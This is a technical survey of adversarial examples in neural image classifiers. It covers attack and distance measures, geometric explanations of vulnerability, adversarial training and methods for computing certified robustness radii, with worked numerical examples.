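# Certified robustness and mechanistic explanations of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

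## Adversarial examples and the two questions asked about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker adjusts its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives another label. Researchers ask two questions about adversarial examples. Some measure how large a change has to be to alter the network's answer, and try to prove that no smaller change can do so. Others look for the reason such small changes work, whether in the training data, the training process or the network's internal computations.

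Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because solving this exactly is hard, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss (a number that measures how badly the output fits a given label), and adjusted the weighting until the network assigned the wrong label. On AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, they turned randomly chosen, correctly classified photographs into "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They reported success on every sample they tried, for every network they studied.

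Adversarial changes cause errors because of their direction rather than their size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The harmful directions are also partly shared between networks. When Szegedy and colleagues distorted digits to fool one network and scaled the distortion up to 0.1, a second network trained on a separate half of the data misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

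The effect does not require depth either. In the same experiments, a linear classifier failed at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that readers had mistaken the finding for a flaw specific to deep networks, when linear classifiers have the same problem. The linear case is convenient to study because one can work it out by hand.

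### Margins, norms and the exact radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, so the prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) instead subtracts the correct class's score from the wrong class's, and some authors use "margin" for a distance between inputs. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in relating differences in scores to distances between inputs.

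Distance is measured with a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a change. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST lets all 784 pixels change by 0.1 at once, giving an l2 length of up to 2.8.

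These norms are an imperfect proxy for whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. A norm bound therefore does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, so choosing a perturbation budget means assuming that it does.

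Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. The exact radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the network's predicted class changes.

A linear classifier with two classes chooses between them by the sign of the score w·x + b. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. A change r to x reaches the boundary, where the score is 0, when w·r = −8. For a given l2 length, the change that lowers the score most points in the opposite direction to w, and each unit of length lowers the score by the l2 norm of w, which is 5. The l2 distance from x to the boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6, and the smallest change that reaches it is (−0.96, −1.28).

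Under the l-infinity norm the cheapest attack is different. Every coordinate may use the whole budget, so the attacker moves both by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight. One unit of budget lowers the score by |3| + |4| = 7, the l1 norm of w, and the distance is 8/7, or about 1.14. In general:

- l2 distance = |w·x + b| / (l2 norm of w)
- l-infinity distance = |w·x + b| / (l1 norm of w)

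With more than two classes, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the same formula to each rival class, dividing the margin by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and takes the smallest result. The nearest rival is not always the one with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 3 is at distance 1, while a rival that trails by only 2 with a weight difference of norm 1 is at distance 2.

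A deep network has no fixed counterpart to a linear classifier's weight vector, because the gradient of each score depends on the input. The DeepFool method replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. According to the paper that introduced it, the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change.

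### Searching for a failure

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent. The gradient here is the rate at which the loss changes as each input coordinate increases, with the network's weights held fixed. Under an l-infinity budget ε, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
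3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: pull any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from another random point, and keep any input that changes the answer.

In the linear example, an attack that starts at x with a budget of 1.2 and steps of 0.5 lowers the score from 8 to 4.5 and then to 1 in its first two steps. The third step would move both coordinates 1.5 away from their original values, but the projection cuts this to 1.2. The final score is 8 − 1.2 × 7 = −0.4, which changes the answer. With a budget of 1.1, the score stops at 0.3 and the attack fails.

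A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on how hard the attacker searches. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% against one gradient step, 93.2% against forty steps, and 89.3% against a hundred steps with twenty restarts. They also ran the search from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that such a search might miss isolated points with higher loss.

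### Bounds from both sides

A successful attack finds a perturbed input for which the answer changes, so the exact radius is at most the size of that perturbation. A failed attack gives no bound on the radius, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) explains. The failure at 1.1 in the linear example is conclusive only because the signs of the weights show where the worst point in the allowed range lies. An attacker generally does not know where that point is for a deep network.

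A certificate is a proof that every input within some distance receives the same answer. That distance is the certified radius, and it can never exceed the exact radius. Some methods obtain it by bounding how far the scores can move from layer to layer, others by averaging answers over random noise. So:

certified radius ≤ exact radius ≤ size of any successful attack

ReLU units output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. For networks built from them, computing the middle term directly is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, mention an exact solver that can take several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons.

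They also measured the gap between the two bounds. On ten MNIST images, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's bound on the radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On ten images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These samples are small, but error rates over the MNIST test set also show a gap. For error rates, attacks give the lower bound and certificates give the upper, the reverse of their roles for the radius. For one network at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent caused errors on 15.86% of the test images, while a fast certification method left 71.34% without a certificate. An exact solver with a time limit of one hour narrowed the range to 16.25%–34.37%. It raised the lower bound by less than half a percentage point and cut the upper bound by more than half, which suggests that the gap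 came more from the looseness of the fast certification method than from the weakness of the attack.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "certification gap" for the share of inputs left undecided at a given budget. An exact method closed this gap for an MNIST classifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). At the same budget of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and certified all the others.

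### Adversarial training

If attacks are easy to generate, one can train a network on them, which is called adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a two-level problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each example is the largest that any change within the budget can cause. In practice, one attacks each batch with projected gradient descent, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked examples. A theorem from optimisation justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss falls anyway.

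Their CIFAR-10 network of 2017 classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The method provides no certificate, so a better attack could lower the 45.8%. Certified training instead optimises a provable bound on the worst-case error. For networks trained this way, Salman and colleagues found that the two bounds on the radius differed by a factor of less than 1.5 on MNIST.

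### From distance to cause

Knowing every radius would not explain why the boundary lies where it does. For example, Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool on three image datasets to estimate the distance from images to the boundary after each pass through the training data. These estimates are upper bounds because they come from an attack. For both training and test images, the average distance rose sharply after the first pass and then declined, even late in training when error rates were already low. Adversarial training made the decline considerably smaller. The researchers offered no explanation for the decline. Overfitting was a poor explanation because test error was falling over the same period, and so was a lack of capacity, because the same architecture behaved differently under adversarial training.

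A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal components that produce a behaviour. Researchers test it by predicting the effect of changing those components. For adversarial vulnerability, the components may be weights, units or directions in a layer's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next). The explanation must also predict which parts of the input successful attacks change, in which direction and in what proportion, and how altering or removing the components will affect those attacks.

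The linear classifier satisfies all of this. Its components are the weights 3 and 4, which determine the smallest attack in either norm. If the second weight is set to zero, the formula predicts that attacks will leave the second coordinate unchanged and that both distances will become 4/3. The l2 distance falls from 1.6 and the l-infinity distance rises from 1.14, so the edit makes the classifier less robust in l2 and more robust in l-infinity. Here the same two weights determine both how far away the failure is and what causes it, but in a deep network, answering one of these questions may not answer the other.

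An explanation can easily meet one of these demands and miss the rest. It is easy to give a component a plausible label, but the label is weak evidence that the component does anything in particular. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units and found that the images for a random direction in activation space looked just as coherent. It is also easy to predict an attack's direction from the gradient, but the gradient does not identify any component.

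Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, try to meet all the demands in a small artificial network. It has fewer hidden dimensions than classes, so the directions that represent the classes must overlap, which is called superposition. Those directions are the named components, and the authors derived the best attack from them. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this attack with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored 0. The match is not very surprising, because the network is linear up to its final scores and the derived attack is the gradient of the margin. The intervention is more informative. When the authors gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlap disappeared, and none of 1,000 attempted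 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. They conclude that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

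## Explaining vulnerability by the shape of the decision boundary

A geometric explanation of adversarial examples considers only where a classifier's decision boundaries lie in input space, without referring to its internal components. Its supporters argue that in a space of thousands of dimensions, a boundary can pass very close to almost every image even though random changes almost never reach it. They also argue that nearly any classifier of such data will have a boundary like this, whatever it computes. There is good evidence that trained networks have such boundaries, but it is much less clear that they must have them.

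### Measuring distance and curvature

The DeepFool attack estimates the distance to a deep network's boundary by reapplying the linear distance formula at each step, with the gradient of the margin in place of the weights. Suppose a two-class network has the score x² + 4y² − 4, so that its boundary is an ellipse, and the input is (2, 2). The score there is 16 and its gradient is (4, 16), with norm 16.5, so the first step has length 16/16.5 = 0.97. It ends at (1.76, 1.06), where the score is still 3.6. After four steps the point is practically on the boundary, at (1.57, 0.62), which is 1.45 from the start. The nearest boundary point is 1.42 away, so the single linear approximation greatly underestimated the distance and the full procedure slightly overestimated it. The full procedure gives an upper bound on the distance, while the single approximation gives no bound.

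The size of these errors depends on how the boundary curves. Fawzi and colleagues, as cited by Mickisch and colleagues, measured the boundary near natural images and found it flat in most directions and curved in very few, with a bias towards negative curvature. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along its surface. They are all 0 for a flat surface and all 1/r for a sphere of radius r. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) count curvature as positive where the boundary bows towards the image and negative where it bows away.

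They computed these curvatures at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using ten attack directions per image. Every point had curvatures of both signs, and for networks with standard training the average tended to be negative. Curvature was notably larger among the attack directions than among random ones, which is consistent with the boundary curving in only a few directions. Adversarial training flattened the boundary.

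Paiton and colleagues also dispute earlier curvature formulas, which they tested on spheres. A formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli did badly. On spheres of radius 1, where every curvature is 1, its average error ranged from 24 to 150. Their case against a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues is weaker. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, the error they report is always 1/(nr), which is what n − 1 correct curvatures and one superfluous zero would produce. One extra zero among thousands of curvatures would not change the finding that most directions are flat.

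### Random and worst-case changes

If a linear classifier has 10,000 input coordinates and every weight is +1 or −1, the l2 norm of its weights is √10,000 = 100. For an example with a score of 50, an l2 change of 50/100 = 0.5 can bring the score to zero. Each coordinate moves by only 0.005, but all 10,000 movements lower the score.

Now let the change have norm R and a random direction. Its coordinates have a typical size of R/100, and their signs are independent of the signs of the weights, so most of the contributions cancel. The sum of 10,000 such terms has a standard deviation of √10,000 × R/100 = R. For a typical fluctuation to match the score, the random change therefore needs a norm of about 50, which is 100 times the norm of the worst-case change. Even then it changes the answer only about one time in six, because half of all fluctuations raise the score and most of the others are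 too small to cancel it.

The ratio of 100 is the square root of the number of inputs, so for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it would be 28. The distortions that made the networks of Szegedy and colleagues misclassify digits were about 17 times smaller than the noise that left half the digits correctly classified, which is at least the same order of magnitude.

High dimension explains this ratio but not the 0.5. If every coordinate of the input had been 1 in size and had the same sign as its weight, the score would have been 10,000 and the boundary would have been 100 away. The boundary is close because the score is small for a classifier with so many weights, and the calculation takes that score as given.

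### Concentration of measure

A more ambitious argument is meant to derive the short distance too. Suppose that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates. Nearly all of them then have a norm close to 100, and two typical inputs are about 141 apart. Suppose also that some region, such as the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, has a probability of 1%. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a region of given probability has the fewest inputs near it when it is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). A half-space with probability 1% begins 2.33 from the centre. So at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of the region, whatever its shape, which is a tiny distance compared with the typical norm of 100.

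Natural images do not follow a Gaussian distribution in pixel space. Fawzi and colleagues, as summarised by Mickisch and colleagues, instead assume that a smooth generative model produces the images from random vectors in a latent space. Because the model is smooth, a small change to the latent vector makes a small change to the image. Under these assumptions, every classifier is vulnerable if the latent space has many dimensions.

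The argument applies to every classifier, including the correct labelling. If each class has an appreciable probability, it therefore implies that most images are a small change away from images that truly belong to another class. People do not observe this with photographs, so the argument's assumptions probably fail for photographs at the relevant scale.

The most likely weak point is the number of latent dimensions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. The typical norm in a 20-dimensional Gaussian is 4.5, so a distance of 2.33 is no longer small by comparison. The method behind the higher estimate can undercount when samples are limited, so the true number of dimensions may be larger.

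Distances between real images do not concentrate much either. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, cite a theorem on when the largest and smallest distances in a random sample become nearly equal as the dimension grows. For the CIFAR-10 training set, they divided the difference between the largest and smallest distances by the smallest and obtained about 10. The farthest pair of images is therefore about eleven times as far apart as the nearest pair, though they consider the ratio small. The ratio would be well below 1 for uniformly random points in the same space.

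### Low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space

If images occupy only a few of the input space's dimensions, an attacker can perturb them along all the others. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a smooth low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and assume that the classes do not touch. A robust classifier has to be correct everywhere within ε of these surfaces. If the surface were a two-dimensional sheet of paper, the points within a millimetre of it would form a solid slab. Training data come only from the sheet, so a classifier can label every point on it correctly and still fail elsewhere in the slab, where an attacker can search. The number of directions leading off the surface grows with the codimension, the difference between the dimension of the space and that of the data.

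Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that the best boundary depends on the norm. If two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3, the most robust boundary under the l2 norm is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both. Under the l-infinity norm in 10,000 dimensions, by their formula, the most robust boundary comes within an l2 distance of 0.03 of the inner sphere. Increasing robustness in one norm can therefore reduce it in another. They use this to explain why a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks fell to 35% accuracy under l2 attacks.

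High codimension allows a decision boundary to pass close to the data but does not require it to. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell themselves prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can be robust with far fewer samples than a method that guarantees correct answers only in balls around the training points. Something about how networks learn must therefore bring the boundary close to the data.

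In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation of adversarial vulnerability based on the shape of the decision boundary. They trained a network on a flat sheet of points in a three-dimensional box, with two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The network learned a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below the points of one class and rising slightly above those of the other. Vertical walls between the squares would have kept the boundary away from most points.

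On their account, a fast "clinging" phase of training pushes the boundary towards misclassified points, and so towards the sheet, and a slower "dimpling" phase then bends it so that each point lies on the correct side. The dimples can stay shallow if the score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet. With a slope of 100 per unit of height, a dimple 0.01 deep gives a point a score of 1, and an attacker can change the point's classification by moving it slightly more than 0.01 in that direction.

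The model explains several observations. Perturbations look like faint noise because they run perpendicular to the direction toward any real image of the target class. Adversarial training thickens the sheet, so the dimples must be deeper and the boundary must turn more sharply between classes, which lowers accuracy. With deeper dimples, the smallest successful perturbation has a larger component along the sheet, so it begins to resemble the target class.

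Evidence from real training runs only partly fits the two phases. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that the boundary moved towards them during training, much as Shamir and colleagues would expect. But images were already very close to the boundary before training began, and their average distance from it rose early in training and fell later, the opposite of clinging followed by dimpling. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, still calls the model a hypothesis.

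Salvatore and colleagues instead measure the regions on either side of the boundary. They estimate the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from images of uniform noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. Their main measure is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals k when the variance is spread equally over k directions. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class.

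They argue that no input is far from a region that extends in nearly every dimension. In a toy model with random ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. As they had predicted, higher-dimensional regions were associated with lower accuracy under attack and shorter distances to the class region across 18 networks.

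The toy model gives the right trend but overestimates the distance. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel, an l2 length of at most 1.7, reduced the accuracy of the paper's standard network to 0%. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Uniform noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum, and if every noise image has a member of the class nearby, the samples will have a similar ratio. The high dimension may then result from the closeness that it is supposed to explain. One of the paper's controls adds to this suspicion, because for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of gibberish gave a region of the same dimension as real descriptions did.

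### Boundary distances and volumes

Paiton and colleagues measured how many directions lead to a nearby decision boundary. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, they searched for the smallest l2 change that altered a network's answer. They then searched for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued this way for up to 50 directions in total, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They tested two architectures, each with standard and with adversarial training. Because they used an attack to find these changes, the measured distances are upper bounds on the true ones.

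For one pair of networks they report accuracy at several lengths, scaled to each network's accuracy on unaltered images. Undoing that scaling gives the number of the 100 images that kept their correct label:

| l2 length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
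| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

With standard training, a change of length 0.5 in any of the first ten directions was enough to make the network misclassify every image. The search found all 50 directions for every image, and the distance needed for misclassification grew slowly after the first few. This is strong evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated points. It is still compatible with random noise failing to fool the network, since 50 directions are few among 3,072.

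An exact search of this kind on a linear classifier with ten classes would stop after nine directions, because only nine weight differences separate the predicted class from the others. Finding 50 directions suggests that the boundary bends on the scale of these distances, although an inexact search could also inflate the count.

The evidence is weaker for directions between these 50. Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions in each subspace and found that the boundary was usually close there too. But they discarded directions in which the boundary lay outside the legal pixel range, so their average distances are probably too short. At times they kept as few as 40% of the directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

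Burfitt and colleagues measured the boundary's total extent, which they call its volume. They drew 100,000 random points from a chosen region and used a single-gradient-step attack to find what share had an adversarial example within a small distance ε. For small ε, this share is roughly proportional to the amount of boundary in the region. They did this around the training images and around boundary points on the lines between images of different classes. They varied dropout, the random removal of units during training, from 0 to 0.5, and trained ten networks at each setting.

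For convolutional networks, the boundary's volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, and fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The study included no adversarially trained networks, so it cannot show how adversarial training changes the volume. Volume is also a poor guide to the exact radius, because a flat boundary that passes close to every image can have less volume than a crumpled one far away.

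### Orientation and transfer

The table's two columns for the first direction show that geometry alone cannot fully explain vulnerability. The networks share an architecture, a dataset and a 3,072-dimensional input space, but the median distance to the boundary is below 0.25 with standard training and above 0.5 with adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did. The dimension of the space and the shape of the data allow the boundary to be close, but training determines its distance and orientation.

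Transfer between networks is even harder to explain by geometry alone. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the boundaries of different networks nearly coincide because they all lie close to the same images. They use the same idea to explain why a network trained only on adversarial examples, with the attacker's labels, can classify ordinary images well. They argue that its boundary ends up almost where the original network's was. But an attack may fail to transfer even when the boundaries coincide. In the three-dimensional picture, only one line is perpendicular to the sheet at each point, and two networks could still disagree about which side belongs to which class. Image space has thousands of perpendicular directions, and each network's output could change steeply along a different one.

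If the steep directions of two networks were unrelated, the cosine between them would typically be about 1/√3,072, or 0.02, and an attack computed on one network would act on the other like random noise. But in the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, transferred distortions did far more damage than random noise of the same size. The networks must therefore share steep directions as well as distances to the decision boundary.

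It is uncertain how many attack directions different networks share. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) estimated the number by constructing perpendicular attack directions, but they then clipped pixels to the allowed range, which changes the angles. Paiton and colleagues checked this on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions was still perpendicular after clipping. This undermines the estimate, but not the observation that attacks transfer between networks. Any explanation of the shared directions has to come from what the networks have in common, such as slow learning in directions along which the training images hardly vary, or a similar arrangement of learned features.

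## Computing a certified radius from the network's weights

The main methods for computing a certified radius from a network's weights are, roughly from least to most precise, Lipschitz bounds, interval bound propagation, linear relaxation and exact verification. All four are deterministic, unlike randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a certificate that holds with high probability.

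### Lipschitz bounds

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L × d. Suppose that a network's vector of class scores is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm. A change δ to the input then moves the score vector by at most L times the length of δ. The margin of the predicted class over a rival is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 for the predicted class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the margin changes by at most √2 × L × (length of δ). The answer stays the same as long as this is less than the margin over the runner-up, which gives:

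certified radius = margin / (√2 × L)

A margin of 2 with L = 1 certifies a radius of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. If the network has two classes and a single score, the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L, without the factor of √2. In the l-infinity norm, the denominator is 2L because two scores can each move by the full amount in opposite directions.

Only the margin depends on the input, so once L is known, certifying an input takes one evaluation of the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that the margin is a poor guide to robustness without L. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

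Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so the usual approach is to bound L by multiplying the constants of the layers. For a linear layer the constant is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector, and for ReLU it is 1. The product can be far larger than the true constant because different layers may stretch different directions. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2 and the product is 4. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 but the product exceeds a million.

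Researchers therefore design networks for which the product is tight. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A penalty in the training loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Other methods guarantee it by computing orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters, or by taking each training step along the surface of orthogonal matrices. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

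The value used for L must also not be too small. The power method, a common algorithm for computing spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early inflates the certified radius.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit in the network. Under an l-infinity budget ε, each input coordinate starts with a range of ε on either side of its value. For a linear unit, the half-width of the output range is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With weights 3 and −4 and inputs that can vary by 0.1, the output can vary by 0.7. For a single ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the bound on the output y is:

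max(0, l) ≤ y ≤ max(0, u)

At the last layer, the method subtracts each rival class's highest possible score from the predicted class's lowest possible score. If every difference is positive, no change within the budget can alter the prediction. Each calculation checks only one budget, ε, so finding a radius requires repeating it with larger or smaller values.

Each range is correct, but the method discards the relationships between units. If one unit takes its worst value when a pixel is bright and another when the same pixel is dark, both cannot happen at once, yet the calculation allows it.

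### Linear relaxation

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, preserves some of these relationships by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. If l is at least 0, the ReLU neuron's output equals its input, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. A neuron whose input range includes both signs is unstable, and its bounds are:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

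The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. For l = −1 and u = 3, the lower bound is z and the upper bound is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, the output must therefore lie between 0 and 0.75, whereas the interval method allows anything from 0 to 3.

To bound the margin, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if it is negative. Repeating this through the earlier layers produces a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of that function within the budget is its value at the original input minus ε times the l1 norm of its coefficients, as for a linear classifier.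 Most of the gain over intervals comes from letting contributions cancel before taking the worst case. Intervals are sometimes tighter, however. In the example above, the lower line falls to −1 at z = −1, while the interval method correctly gives 0 as the lowest output.

### Exact verification

An exact method treats each unstable neuron as a choice between two linear cases. In mixed-integer programming, every such neuron has a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, with these constraints:

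- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A solver then searches for the smallest margin over all inputs within the budget. If this minimum is positive, the answer is proven stable, and if it is negative, the input that produces it is an adversarial example.

Branch and bound reaches the same result by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an unstable neuron, considers positive and negative inputs to it separately, and computes a linear relaxation for each case. It stops working on cases with a positive bound and splits the others again on another neuron.

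In the worst case, a verifier must check 2^k combinations for k unstable neurons, or about a million for 20 neurons and about 10^90 for 300. Good relaxations eliminate most combinations early, but no known method avoids this growth in general. A larger perturbation budget widens the ranges, which makes more neurons unstable. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite a competition in which leading verifiers could need up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of the cases for a small, adversarially trained network.

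### Two neurons that cancel

A very small network shows how far the methods can disagree. It feeds its input x to two identical neurons, subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

The output is 0.1 for every input. If a positive output means class A, the network always answers A and the exact radius is unlimited. The certified radii at x = 1 are very different:

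| Method | Certified radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.05 |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.05 |
| CROWN | 1.1 |
| Exact verification | unlimited |

For a budget ε below 1, the interval method bounds each neuron between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. It then subtracts the highest value of the second neuron from the lowest value of the first, although the two are always equal. The output's range is therefore 0.1 ± 2ε, so the method certifies a positive output only if ε is below 0.05. The Lipschitz product gives the same radius. The first layer copies x into two neurons and the last subtracts one from the other, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2. The product L is 2, and the radius is 0.1/2 = 0.05.

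Both neurons are stable up to ε = 1, so CROWN replaces each with x, the two terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.1. Beyond ε = 1 the neurons are unstable. CROWN then uses the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second, which gives a lower bound of 1.1 − ε on the output, so the certificate ends at ε = 1.1. An exact method splits the inputs at x = 0, computes an output of 0.1 on both sides, and certifies any radius.

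Deleting both neurons leaves the function unchanged, and then even the interval method certifies every radius. The certificate therefore depends on the weights and the verifier as well as on the network's function. More generally, Leino (2023) explains in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that the inputs at which a classifier is robust depend only on its predictions, while the inputs that a method can certify also depend on how the network implements those predictions. A small certified radius may thus result only from cancellation that the verifier did not account for.

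### Certified training

Because the certificate depends on the weights, one can train a network to be easy to certify. For interval bound propagation, the training loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at the worst margins the intervals allow, which is an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the budget could cause. Starting with the full budget makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with the ordinary loss and gradually increased both the budget and the weight given to the worst-case loss (as recounted in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Training for Lipschitz certificates instead penalises any margin below √2 × L × ε.

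In the network with two cancelling neurons, suppose that both input weights are c instead of 1. The interval bound becomes 0.1 ± 2cε, so reducing c from 1 to 0.5 doubles the certified radius to 0.1. The network's output doesn't change, because the two neurons still cancel. But networks also subtract similar quantities for useful purposes, such as detecting a faint edge between neighbouring pixels. Certified training penalises this too, even where the result would have been robust.

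Such penalties are one reason certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mangal and colleagues call the effect over-regularisation and acknowledge that it can also reduce a network's true robustness. Accuracy would fall even with a perfect verifier, because the network must be correct throughout a ball around each image, which is harder to learn than being correct only at the images. The network also cannot rely on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

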